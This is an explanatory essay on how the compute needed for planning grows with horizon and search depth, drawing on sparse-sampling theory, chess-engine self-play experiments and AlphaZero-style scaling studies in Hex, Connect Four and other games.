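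Making decisions is harder than forecasting, because the planner has to compare what would happen after each action. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives a method for this. From the current state, the program simulates each of $k$ actions $C$ times, then repeats this from every resulting state, to depth $H$. It then works backwards, averaging over the simulated outcomes of each action and choosing the action with the best average. This takes about $(kC)^H$ simulated steps, however many states the world has. With two actions and three samples of each, every state has six branches, even if each action could lead to a billion different outcomes.

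This answers RussellThor's argument when the possibilities that multiply are things that might happen to the planner, but not when the number of available actions grows, since the method tries them all. The method's guarantee also requires an enormous number of samples. Suppose there are two actions, each step's reward is at most 1, rewards lose 10% of their value with every step of delay, and the planner will accept a total loss of 0.1. The formula gives about nine trillion samples of each action at every state, and a lookahead of 101 steps. The required number of samples also rises with the horizon, because small errors at each level must not build up. The compute needed for the guarantee therefore grows somewhat faster than exponentially.

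Kearns and colleagues also proved that some problems require at least $2^H$ simulator calls if the planner has no other information about the problem. Their example is a tree with two actions at each step and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. The earlier steps give no information about where the reward is, so the planner has to try a large share of the leaves. Sampling works when many futures give similar information about a choice, but it fails in this tree because only one leaf shows which actions are best.

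In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) avoid exponential growth under stronger assumptions. Their program draws one shared set of possible states for each future step, instead of a separate set for every action. To evaluate an action, it gives more weight to the shared states that the action makes likely. In the simplest case they analyse, the number of simulated states needed grows roughly as the fifth power of the horizon, so looking twice as far ahead requires about 32 times as many.

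This works only if the shared set represents the likely results of every action well. If different actions lead to completely different parts of the world, as in the tree with one hidden reward, the shared states are of little use. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman tested the program on three simulated control tasks. In one, it planned 50 steps ahead in under a second and matched or beat two tree-searching programs that were given up to a second per decision. It ran on a graphics processor while the other two ran on a CPU, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing states.

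### Less detail further ahead

People rarely plan the distant future in as much detail as next week. Someone planning 15 years ahead might divide the time into blocks of one, two, four and eight years, and make one broad choice for each. With ten options per block, there are 10,000 plans to compare. With ten options every year, there would be $10^{15}$. Doubling the horizon adds about one more block, which multiplies the number of plans by ten, so the compute needed grows as a fixed power of the horizon.

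Programs can reduce detail in similar ways. Kearns and colleagues analysed a version of their method that takes fewer samples at deeper levels, because later rewards count for less. If rewards lose 10% of their value per step, a state ten steps ahead gets about an eighth as many samples as the current one. Sampling this way reduces the running time to its square root with little loss of accuracy. *Continuous Monte Carlo Graph Search* (Kujanpää, Kannala and Babadi, 2022) groups similar states at each future step into a limited number of clusters and chooses actions for each cluster instead of each state. When the number of samples was limited, it outperformed comparable methods on several simulated control and navigation tasks.

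Coarse planning works if the best choice now does not depend on the details the plan leaves out. A buyer can probably ignore which street a future railway will follow when choosing between two towns, but not when choosing between two houses on possible routes.

### Planning again after new measurements

The method of Kearns and colleagues chooses one action, carries it out, observes the result and plans again, so it doesn't have to choose later actions in advance. Acting for a thousand steps then takes a thousand searches of moderate depth instead of one search a thousand steps deep.

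RussellThor applies a similar idea to engineering, where measuring the state of a new device at step ten of a twenty-step process eliminates many possibilities. With two options per step, a single twenty-step search covers about a million futures, while two ten-step searches cover 1,024 each. The saving is far greater if the number of options grows with distance from the present, because it returns to two after each measurement. If it starts at two and rises by one per step, a twenty-step search covers about $5 \times 10^{19}$ futures, while two ten-step searches cover about 40 million each.

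For this to work, the planner must evaluate the situation at step ten well and be able to correct or survive its mistakes. A homeowner can postpone deciding on an extension until the railway plans are public, but someone deciding whether to take out a 30-year mortgage has to judge much of the future in advance.

### Stored strategies

A chess player who knows how to win a standard endgame can stop calculating on reaching it. Likewise, a program that has already learned a strategy for the later steps can search a few steps ahead and estimate the rest by following that strategy. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how much search is still needed in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and began with a strategy of choosing actions at random.

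Their algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions from the current position, follows each with $m$ random continuations to the end, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. With $A$ actions per step and a task $T$ steps long, the total cost is

$$T^2 A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

The *effective horizon* is the smallest $H$ for which a program reliably finds the best strategy. In the worst case, the program may have to try nearly every sequence of actions, which takes about $T A^T$ steps. If $H$ is much smaller than $T$, the task is far easier than the worst case for its length.

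In examples from Laidlaw and colleagues, the effective horizon is about as long as the task if only one complete sequence of actions earns a reward. If every correct action earns a reward, the effective horizon barely depends on the length of the task. It stays just as short if the program receives all those rewards together at the end, because random continuations still score better on average after a correct action. Planning therefore takes a lot of compute when early actions make no noticeable difference to the result unless nearly everything after them also goes right, not merely when the result comes after a long delay.

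For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Two standard learning algorithms solved the task within 1.5 million steps of play, while the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ steps. In about two-thirds of 155 game levels and grid puzzles, the action with the best average result under random play was always the right one. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added randomness to the same tasks by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. Choosing the action with the best average result under random play still came within 5% of the best possible result in more than half of them, and looking a few steps ahead solved many of the others.

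These tasks were 10 to 200 steps long and came from benchmarks for learning programs, and such benchmarks probably contain few hopeless cases. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete map of the task, which nobody has for a housing market.

A stored strategy better than random play can shorten the effective horizon further. Stored strategies can also replace search entirely if the planner only has to choose among a limited set of them. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that the amount of simulated experience needed to choose a nearly best strategy from such a set can be finite even when the world has infinitely many states. The amount depends on the complexity of the set, not on the number of possible futures. For strategies that can be adjusted smoothly, the time each round of improvement takes grows only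 in proportion to the horizon.

The result guarantees only that the choice will be nearly as good as the best strategy in the set. A set of simple rules for buying houses may contain none that handles a new railway well, and choosing from a larger set takes more experience. Learning a strategy also takes training compute, which is most useful when many later decisions resemble the ones the program practised on.

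## Experiments: chess programs given more search

In the usual experiment, a chess engine plays a copy of itself that searches a ply deeper or has twice as long to think. To turn the result into rating points, the experimenter runs the Elo formula backwards. If the copy with more search scores a fraction $s$ of the available points, its advantage is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 60% corresponds to a rating advantage of 70 Elo points, and a score of 80% to 241. If every ply added the same number of points, the deeper-searching copy would score the same percentage at any depth.

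### Points per ply

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, ran two experiments that matched versions of the chess machine Belle searching to different depths. In the first, which used twenty-game matches, the three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version. Those results correspond to gains of 241 and 168 rating points for the extra ply. The second, larger experiment matched every depth from four to nine plies against every other. Over the whole range an extra ply was worth about 200 rating points, though ratings rose more slowly above about 2000. The margin of error on a single twenty-game match was well over 100 points in either direction, so a moderate decline in the gain from one ply to the next could easily have gone unnoticed.

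For years other experimenters saw no decline in the benefit of deeper search in chess. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, report that in several experiments the deeper program kept scoring roughly 80%, whereas extra plies were already bringing diminishing benefits in Othello and checkers. They argued that the benefits diminish in chess too.

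Settling the question took thousands of games per match. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) matched Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, against itself, with one side searching one ply deeper. The finished experiment had 24,000 games in eight matches of 3,000. Seven matches covered each pair of neighbouring depths from 5 to 12, and the eighth was between identical copies as a check. Haworth tabulated the results in *Self-Play* (2003).

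| Depths compared | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 |

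The twelfth ply was worth half as much as the seventh. As depth increased, the deeper side won less often and drew more often, but it still lost around one game in nine. Haworth calculated with more than 99.9% confidence that the value of an extra ply really declined, at least when comparing every second ply. Odd and even depths may differ slightly because a different side is to move when the search stops. The only exception to the decline was the seventh ply, which was worth a little more than the sixth.

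Plies are a poor unit for comparing engines, because a modern engine needs far less compute than Belle did to search one ply deeper. Converting to points per doubling requires the effective branching factor. Laskos measured a factor of 3.0 for AnMon, an engine from about the same time as Fritz 6. If Fritz had the same factor, doubling its compute added 0.63 of a ply, so its gains fell from 107 points per doubling at the seventh ply to 53 at the twelfth. With a factor of 4, they would have fallen from 85 to 42. Belle's factor was probably about 5.5, so 200 points per ply equals about 81 per doubling.

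### Points per doubling

Later experimenters mostly varied time or the number of positions searched, which avoids the conversion. hippke, a LessWrong contributor, collected figures for Houdini 3. Going from 2,000 positions per move to 4,000 added 303 points, and the gain then shrank at each of the next ten doublings, to 79 points between two and four million. The last 300 points took slightly more than three doublings, compared with one for the first 300. Chess programmers often quote a rule of 70 points per doubling, which hippke calls "forum wisdom", but on this evidence the rule holds only over a limited range of search sizes.

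A forum thread called *Doubling of time control* reports a similar test of Komodo 9.3, with 3,000 games and eight doublings of thinking time. The shortest games allowed each side 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and the longest about 43 minutes. The doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo points. One participant took the result as a flaw in the Elo system, since an engine with an hour to think obviously plays better than one with a second. Another replied that the figures did not show Komodo getting weaker. Its total gain had reached 766 points and was still rising, though each doubling added less than the one before.

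More recent figures come from Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of measurements by the developers of the strongest current engine. They matched Stockfish 17, playing with a fixed time, against the older Stockfish 14, which had the same time, then four, six and eight times as much. With 10 seconds each, version 17 was 165 points stronger. With 80 seconds against 10, version 14 was 18 points stronger, so three doublings gained it 183 points, an average of 61 per doubling. Starting from 60 seconds, the average was 39. The gains of 61 and 39 come from openings that give one side a clear advantage, with each engine playing both sides. From balanced openings, the gains were 41 and 21.

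Engines that rely on a neural network show the same pattern. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network for two and a half days, using only games it played against itself. The program grows its search tree one position at a time along the lines that look most promising, and each added position counts as one search. Its rating was 1,658 when it played the network's preferred move without searching, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000, and 3,251 with 100,000. The last tenfold increase in searches added 137 points, compared with 469 for the increase from 100 to 1,000.

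| Engine | Shorter search | Points per doubling | Longer search | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 6, assuming a factor of 3 | 6 to 7 plies | 107 | 11 to 12 plies | 53 |
| Houdini 3 | 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move | 303 | 2 to 4 million positions a move | 79 |
| Komodo 9.3 | 10 to 20 seconds a game | 144 | 1,280 to 2,560 seconds a game | 51 |
| Stockfish 14, unbalanced openings | 10 to 80 seconds a game | 61 | 60 to 480 seconds a game | 39 |
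| Stockfish 14, balanced openings | 10 to 80 seconds a game | 41 | 60 to 480 seconds a game | 21 |
| Braun's engine | 100 to 1,000 searches a move | 141 | 10,000 to 100,000 searches a move | 41 |

The exact shape of Braun's curve is uncertain. Each rating comes from 100 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points either way. Braun tested every search budget against two strengths of Stockfish 13 and used the opponent that gave the closer match. Using the easier opponents would put the gains from the last two tenfold increases in search at 245 and 179 points instead of 189 and 137. At 100,000 searches the program also explores 16 lines at once, choosing each before the results of the others are available, which may weaken its play somewhat. The large drop in gains after 1,000 searches is well beyond the margin of error, but the smaller drop after 10,000 is not.

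### Better evaluation leaves less for search to correct

Guid and Bratko (2007) studied diminishing returns by running three engines, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder, on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, instead of having the engines play games. In this type of experiment, an engine searches each position to successive depths, and the researcher records how often one more ply changes its choice of move. Fewer changes mean less benefit from searching further. How quickly the benefit declined with depth depended on how good the position was for the player, on the quality of the engine's evaluation, and to some extent on the phase of the game and the number of pieces left.

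The influence of evaluation makes sense, because an engine that judges positions well will often find the right move at a shallow depth and keep it as it searches deeper. Some match results fit this explanation. In a tournament among Stockfish versions 7 to 15, with five seconds per game, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 32 to 43 points to versions 7 to 11, depending on the version and the openings, but about 25 to version 15, which has a much better evaluation. Braun also trained a smaller network, with less than a thirteenth of the full network's parameters. It gained 176 points from the last tenfold increase in search, compared with 137 for the full network, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the difference.

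Better evaluation may not fully explain the effect, because the stronger engine in each of these comparisons is also closer to perfect play. The effect still complicates any general estimate of the returns to search. An engine with a poor evaluation has more to gain from each doubling, so a large gain per doubling may reflect how poor the evaluation is.

### Draws compress the scale

When returns fall below logarithmic, the compute needed grows faster than exponentially with skill, as RussellThor suggests it does in the real world. RussellThor's mechanism can't explain this in chess, because the rules don't add options as a program looks further ahead. The engine's own search tree doesn't widen either. In a single search from the starting position, Stockfish 17 needed 10 times as many positions to get from depth 20 to depth 30, 7 times as many from 30 to 40, and 10 times as many from 40 to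 50. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by a roughly steady factor but adds fewer Elo points than the one before.

Much of the fall comes from draws. According to Stockfish's FAQ, top engines starting from balanced positions draw nearly all their games against opponents of similar strength. In the FAQ's example, a match ends with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner took over 90% of the decisive games, but its overall score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would correspond to about 390 points. Stockfish 18, the current release, gained at most 46 points over version 17 while winning four times as many pairs of games as it lost.

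In the Fritz experiment, the gain from each extra ply fell much less when draws were excluded. Without draws, the sixth ply was worth 250 points, the seventh about 300, and the eighth, ninth and tenth between 250 and 257. The gain fell clearly only at the eleventh and twelfth plies, to 202 and 193. From the sixth ply to the twelfth, it fell by 23% without draws, compared with 47% when they were included.

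Stockfish's developers have a similar measure. Two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and the measure compares how many of these pairs each engine wins. It ignores tied pairs and counts a 2–0 win double. With unbalanced openings, Stockfish 14 gained 67 points on this scale per doubling of time from 10 seconds and 57 from 60 seconds, a decline of 15%. With balanced openings, it gained 64 and 52, a decline of 19%. Measured in Elo, the declines in the same games were 36% and 48%.

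Excluding draws therefore removes more than half of the decline in these two experiments. Draws have to be counted if the goal is to predict tournament points, and for that purpose the returns do shrink. There is less reason to count them when using chess to study how much search improves decisions, because a better move often doesn't change the result if the opponent can still hold the draw.

Longer games sometimes widen the rating gap between engines. When the developers compared older versions, the gap between Stockfish 8 and 9 grew from 58 points at 10 seconds to 69 at 60 seconds. Engines can also be compared without ratings, by how much extra time the weaker one needs to match the stronger. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 when Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds, and about 16 times as long when it has 60. Extra time may help Stockfish 14 less and less, or Stockfish 17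 may make better use of long searches.

### The ceiling set by perfect play

The gain from more search must eventually fall to zero in any finite game, because an engine that already plays perfectly cannot find a better move. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, told other chess programmers that doubling the speed was once worth about 70 Elo points but now brings top engines almost nothing. In the developers' tests from balanced openings, Stockfish 14 still gained about 12 points when its time doubled from 240 to 480 seconds a game. But on the largest machines Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second, many doublings beyond those tests, and Blass could well be right about balanced openings at that speed.

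Draw rates give a rough estimate of the rating ceiling. *The New Chess World Champion*, a blog post by a chess master who estimates players' strength statistically, considers a human rated 2800 who draws one game in 50 against an engine and loses the rest. The engine scores 99%, so its rating can be no higher than about 3600. It could reach 4000 only if the human drew just one game in 500. Similarly, if the best engines, then rated about 3300, could draw one game in five against any opponent, no opponent could score more than 90% against them, and the ceiling would be below 3700.

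Some rating lists have since put Stockfish 15.1 above 4000, so the ceiling is not a fixed number for chess. This doesn't refute the arithmetic, because engines' ratings depend on the openings, the opponents and the list's calibration. One contributor to the Komodo thread fitted a curve that levels off about 860 points above the 10-second version. On this curve, the next four doublings add 33, 20, 11 and 7 points. A curve of that type always has a ceiling, so fitting it to eight results can't show that the ceiling exists or where it is.

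Laskos had earlier estimated in that thread that Komodo's gains would vanish at a rating of 3700 to 3800. In 2020 Laskos withdrew such general estimates, including any single figure for the gain from doubling time. Laskos said a perfect player could even have a lower rating than an imperfect one if it did nothing to lead weaker opponents into mistakes. A program that looked up the right result for every position would treat all drawing moves as equal, while an ordinary engine might choose the one most likely to provoke an error.

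### Whether self-play exaggerates the gains

Many chess programmers believe that matches between copies of one engine overstate the benefit of search. Both copies evaluate positions in the same way, so when they choose different moves, it is usually because the deeper search found something the shallower one missed. Against an unrelated engine, more games are decided by differences in evaluation that an extra ply does not affect. Adding results together may magnify any overstatement, since Komodo's 766 points are the sum of eight matches between neighbouring time limits. Nobody in the thread reported a direct match between the slowest and fastest settings.

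One comparison by hippke used a different opponent, Stockfish 13. Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a modern processor, with about 200 times the compute, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish, drawing 18 and winning none. That puts it 941 points below Stockfish, at 2689, a gain of 274 points or about 36 per doubling of compute. Komodo gained 715 points from only 128 times the compute. The difference is in the expected direction, but the Rebel figure is based on 18 draws and on combining two rating lists, and Rebel may simply have used the extra compute less effectively.

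Self-play is unlikely to explain why the gains shrink, because they also shrank when Braun's engine played Stockfish instead of itself. But Braun's rating scale still depends partly on self-play. It comes from Meloni (2021), *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which used more than 110,000 games with Stockfish 13 searching between one and 256 million positions per move. Meloni tied the scale to the older engine Fruit where Stockfish and Fruit were close in strength, and used matches between Stockfish settings elsewhere. If those matches inflated the rating differences, Braun's gains are inflated too.

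### A plateau or a logarithmic curve

Early observers of computer chess often concluded that the gains from more search were running out. In a 2005 interview, Ken Thompson recalled that the curve of rating against computing power in the early 1980s was "asymptotic", though Belle was still on the steep part and nobody could tell where the curve would level off. Doubling the computing power then added about 100 rating points.

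Some later commentators suspect that these observers mistook a logarithmic curve for a plateau. Logarithmic returns always look as if they are levelling off when plotted against raw computing power. Thompson had little computing power to spare, could test only a few depths, and apparently never repeated the experiment on later machines. A researcher who expected the curve to flatten could easily have given up on faster hardware even though another hundredfold increase would still have brought large gains.

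This criticism applies to the Belle data, which are too noisy to distinguish a slow decline from a steady gain, but not to the Fritz or Komodo data. Logarithmic returns would form a straight line when Elo is plotted against plies or doublings, and both engines' ratings fall clearly below such a line. Their curves are still far from flat, though. Fritz gained 84 points from the twelfth ply, and Komodo gained 51 from its eighth doubling. Meloni's curve for Stockfish 13 comes closest to a plateau, almost levelling off at the top. But Stockfish played only a few hundred games at the highest setting, and the growing share of draws would flatten the Elo curve even if the moves kept improving.

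## Experiments: trained game players and larger boards

Matches between copies of one chess engine vary the amount of search but leave the board and the engine's knowledge unchanged. With programs that learn by playing against themselves, researchers can also vary the amount of training compute, and can train the same kind of program on larger boards, where each turn has more possible moves. Most of this research uses AlphaZero's method on games small enough for modest hardware.

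### How AlphaZero searches

For each position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a *policy*, which gives each legal move a probability as a first guess at which moves are worth considering, and a *value*, which estimates who will win. The program then tests these guesses with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that dates from 2006. According to Plaat, game programmers had until then believed that a program must try every move, because one that looks harmless might lead to an attack many moves later. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately examines only a sample of moves. It worked much better than minimax in Go, but another ten years passed before a program combined it with neural networks and beat the world's best players.

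The search adds one position at a time to its tree. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for that move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the number of visits to the position. The constant $c$, which is 1.5 in the chess program that Braun trained, sets how much the program explores. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it. The program then updates the averages along the path, reversing the sign at each ply because a good result for one player is bad for the other. After repeating this a fixed number of times, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

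Suppose values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 60%, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 20%, 9 visits and an average value of 0.05. The formula gives 0.21 for A and 0.35 for B, so the program tries B next, even though A has the higher average. Each visit to B shrinks its second term, so if B's average doesn't rise, the program eventually returns to A.

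This makes the search very selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, reports that the program searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), longer thinking time also improved this kind of program more than it improved conventional engines.

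The benefit of a small search depends heavily on what guides it. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a trained network using 100 searches per move won 91% of its games against the same network without search on a 13×13 Hex board. When symbolic rules guided the search instead, the player did much worse with 100 searches than without search, winning only 11.5% of its games against the rules alone, but it won every game with 1,600 searches. These figures come from a single training run. The trained network's score stayed between 96% and 99% with 200 to 1,600 searches, too close to the maximum to show whether its gains were levelling off.

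### How training turns past searches into better guesses

The program learns by playing games against itself and storing what each search found. Suppose the policy first gives move B a probability of 20%, but after 600 searches B has received 70% of the visits. Training adjusts the network so that it gives B a probability closer to 70% before any search. It also moves the value estimate towards the actual result of the game. The next search of a similar position starts from a better guess and can find something new, which is added to the network by further training.

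The program runs many searches during training, so it needs fewer during a game. Braun's training run included 3.25 million games and an estimated 100 billion searches.

### The Hex experiment

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. There are no draws, and the same rules work on a board of any size. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks varied in depth, width and length of training, and all used 64 searches per move. Jones saved copies at intervals during training, giving 2,800 players, and rated them from about 700 million games. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero on every board, and the best trained players matched it.

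For each amount of training compute, Jones took the rating of the best player. The resulting curves have the same shape on every board. The rating stays flat at the level of random play, rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and levels off at perfect play. On the rising part, the fitted rating is

$$R = 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400$$

where $C$ is the training compute, in operations, and $n$ is the length of the board's side. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points, and doubling it adds about 150.

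These returns stay logarithmic until the player is close to perfect, without the long decline seen in chess. Hex has no draws, which may partly explain the difference, but the comparison is loose because Jones varied training while the chess experimenters varied search. Jones also found that a smooth S-shaped curve fits about as well as three straight segments, so the gains may taper somewhat near perfect play.

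The slope depends on the rating method. When Jones rated each player only by its games against one top player, instead of against all the others, ratings rose 600 points for each tenfold increase in compute. This method avoids the errors that cycles among players can cause, but its results were noisier.

### Why twice the compute wins about two games in three

Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time, and that a very simple game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The first player holds 200 of them, so it wins with probability 2/3. In general, a player with compute $C_A$ beats one with compute $C_B$ with probability

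$$\frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with strength equal to compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 400 Elo points in the toy game. Fogelson and colleagues describe the model similarly, as a lottery in which each player's strength is its number of tickets.

The earlier bound on the best of many proposals implied returns that are worse than logarithmic when quality follows a normal distribution. The toy game's Elo returns are logarithmic even with normally distributed numbers, because winning depends only on which player's best number is higher, not by how much. The same process can therefore have logarithmic returns in rating and worse returns in the quality of its best proposal.

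Jones suggests that a Hex player might similarly have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the better strategy winning, but says the match may be a coincidence. The match is also only approximate, since the fitted slope of 510 points implies that a player with twice the compute wins 71% of games instead of 67%, and one with ten times the compute wins 95% instead of 91%. With the alternative slope of 600 points, the figures are 74% and 97%.

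### Larger boards as a test of growing options

Hex allows a partial test of RussellThor's argument about growing options, because a larger board offers more moves at every turn and allows longer games. A 3×3 board has 9 possible first moves and can be filled in 9! (362,880) orders. A 9×9 board has 81 possible first moves and can be filled in 81! orders, a number with 121 digits. Most games end before the board is full, but the number of possible games still rises enormously with board size.

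In Jones's formula, adding one to the board's side length lowers a player's rating by 430 points relative to perfect play. A tenfold increase in compute raises the rating by 510 points, so making up that loss takes $10^{430/510}$, or about 7, times as much compute.

| Board | Possible first moves | Orders of filling the board | Fitted compute for perfect play, relative to 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 9 | 362,880 | 1 |
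| 5×5 | 25 | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 49 |
| 7×7 | 49 | $6.1 \times 10^{62}$ | 2,401 |
| 9×9 | 81 | $5.8 \times 10^{120}$ | about 118,000 |

From the smallest board to the largest, the number of orders grows by a factor of about $10^{115}$ but the compute by only about $10^5$, so most of the extra orders evidently don't need to be considered separately.

The implication for planning depends on how quickly the "board" grows with the horizon. If each step made the side one unit longer, it would multiply the compute by 7, so the cost would grow exponentially. If each step added only one space to the board, the cost would grow more slowly than exponentially, because larger boards need more added spaces for the same sevenfold increase. Going from 3×3 to 4×4 adds 7 spaces, while going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17. The cost would grow faster than exponentially only if each step lengthened the side by more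 than the previous step did.

The evidence for a constant factor of 7 is limited, because there were only seven board sizes and the formula assumes the same factor for all of them. If the factor instead rose from 5 for the first enlargement to 10 for the last, the total increase would be about 151,000, not far from the 118,000 that a constant factor of 7 gives, and the two predictions for the 6×6 board would differ by a factor of only 1.6. Jones found that fits to the smaller boards predicted results on the larger ones, and that the errors shrank as the fit included more boards. This makes a strong acceleration unlikely within this range, but a mild one is still plausible.

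The factor also varies with the rating method, and is nearly 10 when Jones rates players only against the top player. Two other figures in the paper's text disagree with its fitted formula. According to the text, the gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 points with each increase in board size, but the formula gives about 270. The compute needed to improve on random play quadruples with each increase according to the text, but only doubles according to the formula. The formula's 270 points agrees better with the 2,000-point gap that Jones reports between random and perfect play on the 9×9 board.

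A more basic limitation is that a larger Hex board only offers more moves of the same kind. A network can use the same connecting patterns all over the board, but someone who has learned only how interest rates affect house prices may have to forecast the effect of a railway. Jones also trained a separate player for each board size. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), which studies wargames on hexagonal grids rather than the game of Hex, found that an AlphaZero-style player coped with new terrain and different numbers of units but did not extrapolate well to larger maps.

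Finally, these compute figures are for training. Every player used 64 searches per move on every board size, although each search took more computation on larger boards because the networks were larger. The experiment therefore measures how much more compute it takes to learn a larger game, while RussellThor's claim is about the compute needed to look further ahead within a single game.

### Trading search for training

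Jones also tested some of the 9×9 players with between 1 and 512 searches per move, to see how far search could make up for less training. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute, down to a minimum of a single search.

Whether more training or more search uses less total compute depends on how much the program will be used, because training happens once and every move needs a new search. Under Jones's trade-off, training a program ten times as much allows its search to be cut by a factor of 15. This reduces total compute if the program would otherwise have spent more than about ten times its original training compute on searches over its lifetime.

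Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other at such similar rates. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve the decision in only one position, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions the program might meet. Training is therefore less efficient for any one position, but its benefits last.

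Search can replace training only up to a point. As each of Jones's players searched more, its strength followed an S-shaped curve and eventually stopped rising. Braun's chess results suggest that a small network can need far more computation than a large one to reach similar strength. Braun's smaller network, less than a thirteenth the size of the full one, had a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move. The full network reached 2,925 with only 1,000, although the smaller network did several times as much arithmetic per move.

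In another of Braun's comparisons, a network's lead over a smaller imitator grew from 176 points when both had 25 searches per move to 258 when both had 250. Better knowledge can therefore make search more valuable at first, even if it leaves fewer errors for a very long search to correct.

Network size involves a similar trade-off, because a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four players of different sizes the same computation per move, so the larger networks ran fewer searches. Ratings rose with network size only up to a point, and that point came at a larger size when players had more computation per move.

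### Connect Four, Pentago and single-player games

Neumann and Gros's main experiment tested whether Jones's logarithmic returns appear in other games. They trained players for Connect Four, which offers at most 7 moves per turn, and Pentago, which offers up to 288 because a player places a piece and then rotates a quarter of the board. They repeated each training run six times and rated more than 2,000 players in all.

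In both games, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 220 Elo points to the best players, until they approached perfect play. The gain was the same even though one game allows up to about 40 times as many moves per turn as the other. With ample training, making the network ten times larger added about 350 points in both games.

The slope is less than half of Jones's. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied network depth and they did not. They also left most training settings untuned and warned that tuning could change the figures. The logarithmic pattern is therefore better established than any particular number of points per tenfold increase.

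Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted the Connect Four results with a curve whose slope can change, and used it to predict results they had left out of the fit. With enough bends, such a curve can fit almost any smooth trend, and the Connect Four curve has to bend near perfect play. Their fit is therefore consistent with logarithmic returns below that level, but it is a reason not to extend a straight line indefinitely.

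Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They trained programs without tree search on two single-player games, Starpilot and the exploration and combat game Craftax. To calculate Elo ratings, they ran every program on the same 1,024 game set-ups and counted the higher score on each as a win. They fitted a line to the results from smaller training runs, then trained programs with up to 100 times as much compute as the largest of those runs.

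| Game | Elo gain from ten times the training compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | With ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number game | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Hex | 510 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 60% | 78% |

At 100 times the compute, both programs were about 80 points below the line. That is a modest error for such a long extrapolation, but it may be the start of a decline. For programs sized by Zheng and colleagues' formula, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, less than the fitted slope in both cases.

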